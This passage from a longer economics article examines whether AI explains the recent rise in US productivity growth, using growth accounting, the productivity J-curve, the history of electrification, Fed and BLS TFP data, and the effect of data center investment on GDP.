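Brynjolfsson is well ahead in his bet with Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s. The stake is $400, but in March 2025, when he was already ahead, Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that it was "more of a reputational bet". McAfee noted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that Brynjolfsson had not claimed victory by the time of his *Financial Times* article.

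Brynjolfsson's lead has grown since. Productivity growth of 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, plus the December revision, amounts to a total gain of about 16%. Averaging 1.8% a year over the whole decade requires a gain of about 19.5%. He therefore needs growth of about 0.9% a year for the rest of the decade, which is below even Gordon's figure of 1.1% for the 2010s.

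Gordon's later research makes the threshold look less ambitious. If growth in the 2010s would have been 1.9% without the layoffs and rehiring, as Gordon and Sayed calculated, Brynjolfsson could win without any improvement in the underlying rate. Gordon told Marketplace that he expected AI to raise productivity, but by less than electricity or the computer had, and that he would be happy for the economy's sake if AI surprised him.

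Much of Brynjolfsson's lead also predates the AI tools he wrote about in 2026. Based on the official growth rates, more than a third of the productivity gain since the end of 2019 had occurred by 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning in *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*. That looks low now that he needs growth of only 0.9% a year, but only 14 people contributed, and the forecast is undated and may predate the recent data. He could still lose. Productivity rose by less than half a percent in total between 2021 and 2023, and another slump like that, or a large downward revision, would use up most of his margin.

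## Why might AI's gains show up years late?

Businesses can use a new technology for decades before national productivity growth picks up. Solow (1987) gave the most famous statement of this puzzle: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Torsten Slok has adapted the line for AI. It comes from *We'd Better Watch Out*, Solow's review of a book about American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable machinery had revolutionized manufacturing, but wrote that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, because any break would depend on how effectively firms used the machines. Solow called this a cop-out and pointed out that productivity growth had slowed during the supposed revolution, even in Japan.

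Growth eventually rose in the mid-1990s, and economists have proposed several reasons for the delay. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews the most common ones, including that computers were a fairly small share of GDP and of the capital stock, so even large gains from them would barely have moved the national totals. The rise also appeared late in the statistics. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, recalls in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that the data arriving in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration, while later revisions put its start before 1995.

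Brynjolfsson gives more weight to the time and money firms need to reorganize around a new technology. The standard example is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David compared with the computer in 1990.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how manufacturers moved between 1880 and 1930 from this system to a separate electric motor on each machine. Many first adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a section of the old shafting to drive a group of machines. Group drive let owners keep their buildings and layouts, but most of the old constraints remained.

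David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, so materials moved through the plant faster. Buildings could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafts, and changing one department no longer meant stopping the whole factory. For about three decades before the 1920s, total factor productivity (TFP) in US manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

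Factory owners had good reason to wait, because replacing plants that still worked was unprofitable and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave many firms a reason to build new factories.

Changes in the labor market also contributed to the surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the First World War, and by the early 1920s the hourly pay of industrial workers, adjusted for prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. David and Wright attribute the exceptional growth of the 1920s to the combination of the new factories and the new labor market. Even in this textbook case of a delayed payoff, the surge came at the right time but had a second major cause, which is a reason for caution about crediting AI with the growth of the 2020s.

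Newer research also raises doubts about how long individual factories had to wait for gains from electricity. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) found that the labor productivity gains were "rapid and long-lasting". They compared industries that needed more or less energy, in places nearer to or farther from early hydroelectric plants, using data by industry and county from 1890 to 1940. In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) studied individual manufacturers in North Carolina and found that those that electrified raised their productivity relative to those that did not.

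These findings are compatible with a slow response in national productivity, because electricity spread slowly. Damron reports that its share of power in US manufacturing rose from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930. If factories gained quickly once they electrified, most of the national delay came from those that had not yet done so. The same could be true of AI, in which case its heaviest users should already show clear gains. But if firms need a decade to reorganize around AI, even the heaviest users might not show clear gains yet.

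Daly thinks much of today's AI use resembles an electric motor in an unchanged factory. Her example is a lender that uses AI to review loan documents and check the final application, which saves time but leaves the lending process as it was. She also acknowledges that generative AI may never prompt the broader reorganization, in which case the larger gains would never come.

### How the J-curve works

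The factory owners' delay was real, since a plant with a poor layout produces less. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) adds that measurement error can also make gains appear late. Suppose a firm pays a team to redesign its operations around AI. If the same team had built an office building, statisticians would count it as output, as Syverson points out in his article for the Economic Innovation Group. The redesigned operation is also an asset that will help the firm produce more in future, but statisticians count only the hours the team spent on it, so measured productivity is too low.

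The error later reverses. The redesigned operation helps the firm make goods and services that statisticians do count, and the team goes back to ordinary work. Counted output then grows faster than the firm's true output.

An example with invented numbers shows how large these errors can get. A firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. In years 2 to 4, it moves some of them to reorganizing the business. Each worker-year of reorganization is worth one unit when the firm does it, and raises yearly output by 0.2 units from the next year on.

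| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganizing | Counted output | True output | Measured growth | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 | −5.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 91 | 101 | −4.2% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 95 | 5 | 98 | 103 | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 104 | 104 | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 104 | 104 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The reorganization succeeds, and the firm ends up producing 4% more with the same staff. But measured productivity makes the project look like a failure in years 2 and 3. In year 4 measured productivity grows by 7.7%, nearly four times the true rate, mostly because five people have gone back to making goods. That growth rate doesn't last beyond two years, so it isn't the firm's new trend.

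The growth rates in the table are for labor productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state their theory in terms of TFP, and in simplified notation their central result is

measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − (*I* ÷ *Y*) × *g*<sub>I</sub> + (*rU* ÷ *Y*) × *g*<sub>U</sub>.

*Y* is counted output. *I* is the output the firm gives up in a year to build intangible assets, and *g*<sub>I</sub> is the growth rate of *I*. *U* is the stock of intangible assets in use, *g*<sub>U</sub> is its growth rate, and *r* is the yearly return on each unit of it. Growth in *I* makes measured growth lower than true growth, while growth in *U* makes it higher.

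We can check this against year 4 of the example. *I* × *g*<sub>I</sub> is the change in investment, which falls from 10 units to 5 and so adds 5 units to counted output. The assets in use grow from 5 units to 15, and at a return of 0.2 the extra 10 units add 2 more. Those 7 units are 7.7% of the previous year's output of 91. True TFP growth is zero in every year, because the whole improvement comes from an asset that the firm paid for. Official statistics would still show TFP 4% higher at the end, because they record no new input that could explain the gain.

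In the equation, the error in growth depends more on how fast intangible investment is changing than on how large it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson note in an earlier version of the paper (2018) that the error disappears in the long run, once investment and the stock of assets settle into a steady state, even if firms never stop investing.

### What the estimates show for computers

Companies rarely record this kind of investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from share prices. A firm's market value should reflect everything that will earn it money, including well-trained staff and efficient processes that are not on its balance sheet. Suppose firms with an extra dollar of computer equipment are worth an extra three dollars to investors. The equipment accounts for one dollar, and the researchers treat the other two as the value of the training and reorganization that came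 with it, plus the cost and disruption of installing it. They combine such ratios with national data on computer investment to estimate how much intangible investment the official figures miss.

After correcting for intangible investment related to computer hardware and software, this method puts US TFP 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. If that gap had built up evenly over 30 years, official figures would have missed about half a percentage point of growth a year. The 2018 version, which also examined research and development, reported substantial and continuing effects for software, smaller ones for hardware, and no comparable effect for research spending. Under the equation, this may be because US research spending has been a fairly stable share of GDP for decades, while software spending has grown rapidly.

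These estimates don't fit well with Brynjolfsson's view that AI reached its harvest phase in 2025, about three years after ChatGPT's release. If the official level of TFP was still too low in 2017, then the early undercount still outweighed any later overcount after several decades of business computing. The history of software gives no reason to expect AI to reach that phase so soon, though it could well move faster than computers did because firms already have the networks, devices and digital records it needs.

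The method also has a serious weakness because it requires investors to be right. Share prices can be high because a firm faces little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and the method would count either as intangible investment. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) apply it to the United States, Japan and three European countries, and they too depend on the market values of listed firms. Applied to AI companies today, the method would count any bubble in their share prices as evidence of hidden productivity.

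### If this is the harvest, growth is overstated

If the US is in a harvest phase, Brynjolfsson's theory implies that his own figure for productivity growth is too high. Official statistics overstate growth in that phase because some workers have switched from building assets that statisticians don't count to producing things that they do. For example, if uncounted investment fell from 3% of output to 2.5% in one year, measured labor productivity growth would be about half a percentage point too high, so official growth of 2.3% would mean true growth of about 1.8%.

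For labor productivity, the measure he used, this overstatement occurs only if uncounted investment grows more slowly than counted output. (TFP growth can be overstated sooner, because it also misses the contribution of the new assets.) What is known about AI spending suggests that uncounted investment is growing faster than counted output. Goldman Sachs economists estimated that companies were spending about as much on AI-related intangibles, such as reorganizing workflows and software, as on data centers and other AI infrastructure, according to Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say*. Infrastructure spending was $400 billion in 2025 and would probably reach $700 billion in 2026. The economists said companies usually record the intangible spending as a cost, which masks productivity gains.

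If intangible spending also rose by $300 billion in 2026, the increase would equal a little over 1% of US nonfarm business output. If all the spending took place in the United States and none of it counted as output, measured productivity growth that year would be too low by roughly the same amount. The true error must be smaller, because some of the spending happens abroad and official statistics already treat much software as investment. Maharaj, Forshay and Redmond (2026) suggest in *AI and the rise of software investment* that the rapid growth of measured software investment from 2021 to 2024 may be a sign of AI use.

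Still, if Goldman's estimate is roughly right, American business as a whole was in the investment phase in 2026, and measured growth was strong despite the J-curve. This would support Brynjolfsson's broader claim, since true growth would be higher than the official figures, but it would contradict his account of a harvest. Some firms could be harvesting while others are only starting to invest, but the national figures combine the two.

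Goldman's figure is also an estimate of spending, and spending on reorganization doesn't always create an asset. Semafor mentions a report that Amazon employees were using the company's AI agent for unnecessary tasks to raise their usage scores. That time is wasted, but an economist who counted it as intangible investment would add it to output. The Federal Reserve (2026) agrees that heavy investment typically comes before measurable gains from a general-purpose technology, and warns that AI spending is hard to identify even where companies report investment.

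Counting more intangible investment directly would avoid relying on share prices. A lecture abstract from MS2Discovery, a research institute at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, describes a study that takes this approach and concludes that AI is already visible in US productivity statistics. The study attributes half of productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to software and software research, as well as half of the acceleration compared with 2012 to 2017. This is good evidence that software matters but much weaker evidence about AI, because most of the software businesses bought in those years was not AI.

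### What would count against the theory?

Weak productivity growth fits the J-curve because firms might still be investing, and strong growth fits because they might be getting the returns. Brynjolfsson has used it to explain both. In 2018 he and his co-authors offered it as a partial explanation for slow growth, which was widespread. In a set of slides titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) counted slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In 2026 Brynjolfsson used the theory to explain fast growth. Solow complained that Cohen and Zysman had excused themselves from showing any effect on productivity, and his complaint also applies to a theory used in this way.

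Syverson wrote in August 2026 that even if measured growth stayed slow while AI was widely adopted, this would not show that AI was having no effect. He thinks the undercount can last well over a decade and add up to more than 10% of productivity. He may be right, but growth would also be slow if AI were a disappointment. The 2018 paper acknowledged that rival explanation, which it associated with Robert Gordon, as well as the possibility that the economy was stagnating for other reasons. Past cases don't establish how long the gains should take, either. The same paper cites a half-century of investment and stagnant wages during the British industrial revolution, and the generation it took factories to adapt to electricity.

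Testing the theory therefore requires data beyond national productivity growth, such as surveys of firms' spending. For the J-curve to hide one percentage point of labor productivity growth every year for five years, uncounted investment would have to rise by about 1% of output every year, exceeding $1 trillion annually in the United States by the fifth year. Spending on that scale would show up in payrolls, training budgets and consulting fees. If surveys found only a small fraction of it, the J-curve could not be hiding a large AI effect.

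Comparisons between firms could also count against this explanation. The firms that retrained their staff and redesigned their work first should be the first to pull ahead of similar firms. If they had finished reorganizing years ago and still produced no more per hour than the others, the problem would be with the technology or how they used it. During the harvest phase, the share of working time spent reorganizing should also fall as measured productivity growth rises. If both keep rising, something else is driving the growth.

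Timing is a problem for the claim that generative AI started the acceleration. Productivity growth picked up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Syverson takes this as evidence against AI as the sole initial cause. The J-curve strengthens this objection, because it implies that gains come after a period of investment. Daniel Rock's suggestion that the gains come from the machine learning of the 2010s avoids the problem, since firms had been investing in that for years.

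Syverson thinks it is too early to say exactly where AI is on the curve, and that the answer may depend on how much one infers from his comparison of industries. He co-wrote the theory, so he has no obvious reason to underrate it. He thinks AI could be contributing to growth now even if something else started the acceleration, and that AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts. A long run of fast growth in output per hour would at least show that the gains were not just a measurement effect, because firms can move people from reorganization back to production only once.

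## Is the growth due to greater efficiency or to more equipment?

Equipment contributed slightly more than efficiency in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Output per hour in the private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.2%. Capital deepening (more equipment, software and buildings per hour worked) added 0.9 percentage points, efficiency, measured as total factor productivity (TFP), added 0.8, and a more skilled workforce added 0.4.

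The source of the growth affects how long it can last. Businesses have to pay for equipment and replace it when it wears out, and each extra machine per worker usually adds less than the one before. A better way of working can keep raising output without further purchases.

### The arithmetic for 2025

Growth accounting takes the growth of output, subtracts the part that extra inputs can explain, and calls the remainder TFP growth. In symbols,

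output growth = TFP growth + *s*<sub>K</sub> × *g*<sub>K</sub> + *s*<sub>L</sub> × (*g*<sub>H</sub> + *g*<sub>Q</sub>),

where *g*<sub>K</sub>, *g*<sub>H</sub> and *g*<sub>Q</sub> are the growth rates of capital, hours and workers' skills. The weights *s*<sub>K</sub> and *s*<sub>L</sub> are the shares of income that go to capital and labor, and they add up to 1. Economists use income shares because, in a competitive market, an input earns what it adds to output. If capital receives 39% of income, 1% more capital should raise output by 0.39%. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives

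labor productivity growth = TFP growth + *s*<sub>K</sub> × (*g*<sub>K</sub> − *g*<sub>H</sub>) + *s*<sub>L</sub> × *g*<sub>Q</sub>.

In 2025 output grew by 2.6%, capital by 2.7%, hours by 0.4% and skills by 0.6%. (BLS infers skills from workers' age, education and sex, and what each group earns.) Capital per hour grew by 2.3%, so its contribution of 0.9 points implies a capital share of about 39%, which leaves 61% for labor. Labor input, which combines hours and skills, grew by 1.1%. The calculation is then

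- combined inputs: 0.39 × 2.7 + 0.61 × 1.1 = 1.7%
- TFP: 2.6 − 1.7 = 0.9%, or 0.8% from the unrounded data
- labor productivity: 0.8 + 0.39 × 2.3 + 0.61 × 0.6 = 2.1%, or 2.2% from the unrounded data.

The same breakdown for earlier periods puts 2025 in context. Rounding prevents some rows from adding up exactly.

| Period | Labor productivity growth, per year | From capital deepening | From skills | From TFP |
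|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Productivity growth rose by 0.7 percentage points between the last two business cycles, and total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for about 0.4 of them. On these figures, greater efficiency explains more of the increase than equipment does. But the timing doesn't fit AI well, because TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025, while businesses were adopting AI and spending more on it.

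The official data also show no general investment boom in 2025. Capital grew by 2.7%, the same as in 2023 and 2024 and far below the 4.7% a year in the 1990s. Spending on AI was rising fast, but the capital stock also includes things like warehouses, trucks and oil wells.

BLS has detailed figures for types of capital only up to 2024. In that year, information processing equipment, the category that includes computers, added 0.1 points to productivity growth, compared with 0.5 points a year in the 1990s. Research and development added 0.3 points, and software and other intellectual property added 0.4. AI hardware therefore accounted for very little of the growth in 2024, which was faster than in 2025.

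The 2025 figure for capital is preliminary and may be too low. A $10,000 server that lasts five years has to earn at least $2,000 a year to pay for itself, compared with $500 for a $10,000 machine that lasts 20 years. BLS weights capital by what it has to earn, so replacing long-lived machines with servers raises capital input even if total spending stays the same. But for the most recent year, BLS uses six broad types of asset instead of 90 and groups all business equipment together, so the preliminary figure misses this effect. If businesses shifted toward servers in 2025, the final estimate will probably show more capital growth and less TFP growth. Each extra percentage point of capital growth would lower TFP growth by about 0.4 points.

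### Efficiency gains by industry

BLS figures published on 20 November 2026 show that TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, with wholesale trade in the lead, according to Targeted News Service. *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), the equivalent BLS release a year earlier, reported increases in 13 of 21 industries in 2024. That list counted manufacturing three times: as a whole, as durable goods and as nondurable goods. Without the two subdivisions, the count for 2024 is 12 of 19, so the gains were much less widespread in 2025.

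BLS also named different leaders for 2024, retail trade and agriculture. Their TFP grew by 6.0% and 4.2% that year, while TFP in wholesale trade fell by 1.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (2025). Wholesale trade's lead in 2025 may be partly a recovery from that fall. Its output per hour rose by 4.4% in 2025, as output grew and hours fell.

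In late November the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity News Releases* page still listed the March estimates of TFP growth for the whole sector, 0.8% for 2025 and 1.5% for 2024. Those estimates predate the September overhaul of the national accounts, which raised labor productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points for 2025 and 0.2 for 2024. If the estimates of capital and skills don't change, TFP growth will rise by the same amounts, to about 0.9% for 2025 and 1.7% for 2024, and 2025 will still be the weaker year.

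### Removing the effect of busier workers and machines

TFP also rises when businesses work their existing staff and machines harder. Before a holiday, a bakery's staff may work faster and leave fewer ovens idle. Output per hour goes up, although nobody has found a better way to bake, and it goes back down when the rush ends.

The San Francisco Fed publishes a quarterly series, designed by the economist John Fernald, that tries to remove this effect. Fernald calculates TFP growth in the business sector by the method above, then subtracts the growth of utilization, which covers how hard people work and how many hours a week machines run. Nobody observes effort directly, so he infers it from hours per worker, using a method he developed with Susanto Basu and Miles Kimball. A firm that needs more output quickly tends to lengthen shifts, speed up the work and run its machines longer all at once,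 because relying on only one of these soon gets expensive. A change in hours per worker is therefore a clue to changes in effort and machine use. The three economists estimated the strength of this relationship in different industries, and the quarterly series applies their estimates to new data.

The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page, updated on 10 August 2026, gives the following annualized growth rates. The last row averages the four quarters.

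| Quarter | Labor productivity | TFP | Utilization | Utilization-adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | 4.55% | 3.52% | 1.16% | 2.35% |
| 2025, fourth | 2.33% | 1.02% | 0.72% | 0.30% |
| 2026, first | 0.08% | 0.18% | 2.32% | −2.13% |
| 2026, second | 1.20% | −0.34% | 1.85% | −2.19% |
| Four quarters | 2.04% | 1.10% | 1.51% | −0.42% |

Utilization-adjusted TFP fell by 0.42% over the year. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), using the June update, had reported growth of 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026. Taken at face value, the 0.42% decline implies that American businesses would have produced no more than a year earlier without adding equipment and labor and working their people and machines harder.

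The quarterly numbers are too erratic to take literally, though. Businesses don't forget how to do things, so a fall in technology of more than 2% a year is not believable. Some of that fall must be measurement error, perhaps in the utilization estimate. If employers lengthen the working week because they are reluctant to hire, the method treats the longer hours as a sign of greater effort, even if nobody is working harder. The San Francisco Fed also notes that the quarterly series leaves out other corrections that Basu, Fernald and Kimball made, such as those for imperfect competition.

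Newer data would raise the Fed's four-quarter figure, but probably not by much. Since August, BLS has revised up labor productivity growth by 0.6 points for the first quarter of 2026 and 0.7 points for the second. Adding the same amounts to the Fed's series would lift the four-quarter figure to about −0.1%. Including the strong third quarter of 2026 would also make little difference, because it would replace the third quarter of 2025, which was almost as strong.

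Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, used the same data to break down growth over a longer period, which gives a more reliable picture. From early 2023 to mid-2026, business output per hour rose by 2.5% a year. More capital and higher utilization together contributed 1.3 percentage points of that, nearly double their contribution in 2005–22. Efficiency, which Li measures after removing utilization, contributed 0.7 points, up from 0.5 in 2005–22. Labor productivity growth rose by one point between the two periods, so efficiency accounts for only about a fifth of the acceleration.

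The internet boom was very different. From 1996 to 2004, efficiency grew by 2% a year and supplied about three-fifths of the 3.3% annual growth in labor productivity. Li's figures are the best evidence that the recent acceleration differs from that one, because they average over three years, which smooths out much of the quarterly noise. However, they combine the effects of new equipment and extra effort, and only the equipment remains after a boom.

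Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more pessimistic. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that none of the labor productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 came from TFP, and that TFP growth turned negative in 2026 (冯 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). But according to the official figures, TFP accounted for half the growth in 2024.

### How AI could raise output per hour without raising TFP

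AI could be raising labor productivity even if TFP growth is weak. Suppose a law firm replaces $80,000 worth of a junior lawyer's time with AI services that cost $80,000 to provide, mostly in servers and electricity. The firm does the same amount of legal work in fewer hours, so labor productivity rises, but TFP stays the same because the economy has swapped one input for another of equal cost, as Bob did with his excavator. TFP rises only if the AI services cost less than the labor they replace.

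Abdelrahman and Foerster of the San Francisco Fed find that labor productivity and utilization-adjusted TFP rose together for most of the period just after the pandemic, then diverged after 2022 as investment in AI and data centers surged. They suggest that workers have gained better tools, while broader gains in efficiency have yet to appear. Klein (2026) defines efficiency more strictly in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*. He argues that better machines and harder work don't make workers more efficient because they use more inputs to get more output. His distinction is correct as accounting, but Brynjolfsson's 2.7% refers to output per hour, which includes growth from better machines.

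Data centers can even lower measured TFP for a while, because growth accounting treats a new server as productive from the start. If new data centers raise the capital stock by 1% but produce nothing in their first year, the formula still attributes about 0.4 percentage points of growth to them. Labor productivity has not changed, so measured TFP growth must be about 0.4 points lower. When the servers come into full use, output rises without any new capital, and measured TFP recovers.

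This effect is real but seems too small to explain the recent weakness. In the San Francisco Fed's data, capital growth rose from 2.88% in the first quarter of 2026 to 3.19% in the second. Even if all the additional capital sat idle, it would have lowered TFP growth by only about 0.1 percentage points, while the adjusted series was falling at a 2.2% rate.

Philip Luck, writing for CSIS, found that capital growth had slowed, which is hard to reconcile with heavy investment in technology that makes workers more productive, unless the data badly undercount intangible capital. His result probably depends on the years he compares, since BLS figures show capital growing slightly faster in 2019–25 than in 2007–19, at 2.6% a year instead of 2.4%. In either case, AI could have raised national productivity growth only slightly through additional equipment by 2025. The whole increase in capital deepening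 between the two cycles added only about 0.2 points a year to productivity growth.

Luck also calculates that slower growth in labor input was enough to account for the entire pickup in TFP growth. This means that output growth did not speed up, but businesses sustained it while adding fewer workers. AI could explain this, but so could temporary understaffing, and Luck leaves open whether the gain will last.

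In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far. They write that productivity growth may rise further over the next several years as companies build more data centers and learn to use AI better.

### How much can TFP show?

TFP is a residual, so it includes every error in measuring output, hours and capital. It also reflects much more than technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists returns to scale and the movement of resources between businesses among the causes of changes in TFP. If workers leave inefficient firms for efficient ones, TFP rises even if no firm has improved.

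The income shares are another source of error. Part of the 39% that goes to capital may be profit that firms earn because they face little competition, and that profit doesn't reflect what equipment adds to output. If capital's weight were 30% instead, TFP growth in 2025 would be about 0.14 percentage points higher.

Revisions to total factor productivity (TFP) growth can be large. In December 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that TFP contributed 1.1 percentage points to private business growth in 2024. In March 2026 it put that year's TFP growth in the same sector at 1.6%. Some of the difference may come from method, because the December figure belongs to a set of industry estimates, but half a point is more than the whole improvement in TFP growth between the last two business cycles.

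Errors of this size would hide a modest AI effect in TFP data. Jason Furman, the former White House economist, told 冯 that AI had undoubtedly helped productivity and might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year. A large effect would be easier to detect. If AI had already raised efficiency growth by a full point a year, Li's three-year average should be well above 0.7%.

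As supporters of the J-curve would argue, uncounted investment in training and reorganization is probably holding measured TFP down, but the available estimates are too small to turn the recent figures into a boom. Goldman Sachs' estimate of spending on AI-related intangibles implies that official statistics missed growth worth at most about 1% of output in 2026. Adding all of it to the San Francisco Fed's −0.42% would give growth of about 0.6%. That is still far below the 2% of the internet boom, when businesses were also making investments that statisticians didn't count.

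By contrast, a March 2026 Atlanta Fed survey of nearly 750 executives found that most of their companies' gains from AI came from revenue-based TFP, with less from capital deepening, according to BMO Economics. This is some evidence that AI makes its users more efficient. But revenue can also rise because a firm charges higher prices. And a company that rents AI over the internet owns few of the servers behind it, so what looks like greater efficiency may depend on heavy investment by its supplier.

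### Why Syverson sees the acceleration in TFP too

Syverson says in a footnote to his Economic Innovation Group article that the patterns he describes in labor productivity also hold for TFP. Most of the apparent conflict with the San Francisco Fed's data comes from the choice of period and the adjustment for utilization.

Brynjolfsson compares the 2010s with the years since mid-2022, which include the strong growth of 2023 and 2024. The Fed's figure of −0.42% for utilization-adjusted TFP growth covers a single year that ended with two weak quarters. His footnote doesn't mention utilization, and without that adjustment the Fed's series shows TFP growing by 1.1% over the same year. In the official series, which is also unadjusted, TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year in 2007–19 to 1.0% in 2019–25, which also supports his claim.

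Even after the adjustment, Li finds slightly faster growth in efficiency since 2023 than in 2005–22, so Syverson is right about the direction, but the size of the increase is disputed. Without the adjustment, TFP accounts for more than half of the acceleration in labor productivity between the last two business cycles. That share falls to about a fifth when Li's adjustment and choice of years are used.

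Later data should settle part of this dispute, because people and machines can work only so many hours a week, so utilization can't rise indefinitely. If it levels off and output per hour still grows by more than 2% a year, the growth will have to come from equipment, skills or efficiency. If productivity growth slows when utilization levels off, the estimates that gave utilization a large role will look right.

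## What besides the use of AI could have raised productivity?

Something other than generative AI probably started the acceleration. In an article for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson dates it from mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Economists have proposed several other causes, including data center construction, changes in who is working, and the unusually large number of new firms and job changes after the pandemic. Most of these would explain the faster growth in one part of the period much better than in the rest.

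### The timing argument

Carollo and three other economists at the Federal Reserve Board recently endorsed the timing argument, concluding that the pickup in productivity growth "likely reflects factors that predated" the spread of generative AI. They find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, though adoption is growing fast. They expect it to have large and lasting effects eventually.

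The Board released the paper by Carollo and colleagues on 12 November 2026, though they had finished most of the analysis in June. Data revisions since June have raised estimated growth in 2024, which helps their argument because few firms used AI that year. The revisions have also raised estimated growth in the first half of 2026, which weakens their argument because it leaves more growth that could be due to AI.

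Adoption data from the early years support explanations other than AI. In January 2025, just after the fastest year of the acceleration, only around 6% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in production, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2025). Surveys of workers found wider use, and in one, a quarter had used generative AI at work in the previous week. But ChatGPT was not yet available to the public in the summer of 2022.

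The starting date of the rise is uncertain because pandemic distortions were still pulling measured productivity down in 2022, and economists may disagree about when they ended. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed bulletin, dates the rise above the old trend to "late 2022", about when ChatGPT came out. That is too early for AI to be the cause, since firms would have needed time to adopt it.

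The timing argument explains much less well why productivity growth has stayed close to 2.5% a year since the start of 2024. If one-time adjustments after the pandemic had caused all of the acceleration, growth should have fallen back toward 1.5% as they ended. Either the original causes have lasted or others, possibly including AI, have replaced them. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) provides some evidence for AI's role. It reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, though the sector also sells AI, so the gains may not all come from using it.

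### What data centers add to GDP

Companies can raise national output by building data centers, whether or not anyone gains from the AI that runs in them. Government statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending and then removing the part that went to foreign producers:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

Subtracting imports when calculating GDP matters a great deal for AI investment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy, roughly two-thirds of it for the servers. Suppose a company imports the servers for $3 million and spends the other $1.5 million on American construction, wiring and cooling equipment. Investment rises by $4.5 million and imports by $3 million, so GDP rises by only $1.5 million.

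The effect on productivity depends on how many hours Americans work for that $1.5 million. If a small economy produces $1,000 million in 10 million hours, or $100 an hour, and then installs ten of these racks, its GDP rises by $15 million. If the domestic work takes 50,000 hours, output per hour rises by 1.0%. If it takes 150,000 hours, output per hour doesn't change, because the extra work also produces $100 an hour. Building data centers therefore raises productivity only if it yields more output per hour than the rest of the economy.

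Estimates of AI's share of growth in 2025 differ mainly because some don't subtract imports. Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of the year. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reported his figure as the share of GDP growth that came from data centers and related investment, rounding it to 90%. But Furman's category also includes ordinary office computers and software, and much of the equipment came from abroad. In the first nine months of 2025, the value of servers imported by the United States was almost twice that of a year earlier, and they came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

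After subtracting technology imports, Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology investment added almost 0.3 percentage points to annualized GDP growth in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. GDP growth averaged about 1.6% in the first half, so technology investment net of imports accounted for a little over a quarter of it, rather than nine-tenths. They estimate the share over all nine months at around 20%, although their rounded quarterly figures imply about 15%. Consumer spending added about four times as much to growth as net technology investment did.

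A contribution of 0.4 points to GDP growth is worth about 0.5 points of growth in nonfarm business output, because the sector makes up about three-quarters of GDP. On these estimates, technology investment could have directly added at most half a point to productivity growth, and only if the work had taken no hours of labor. Its part in the acceleration would be smaller still, because companies were also buying computers and software in the 2010s. Building data centers also adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. If companies spent the same amount on them every year, output would be higher than without them, but it wouldn't grow any faster.

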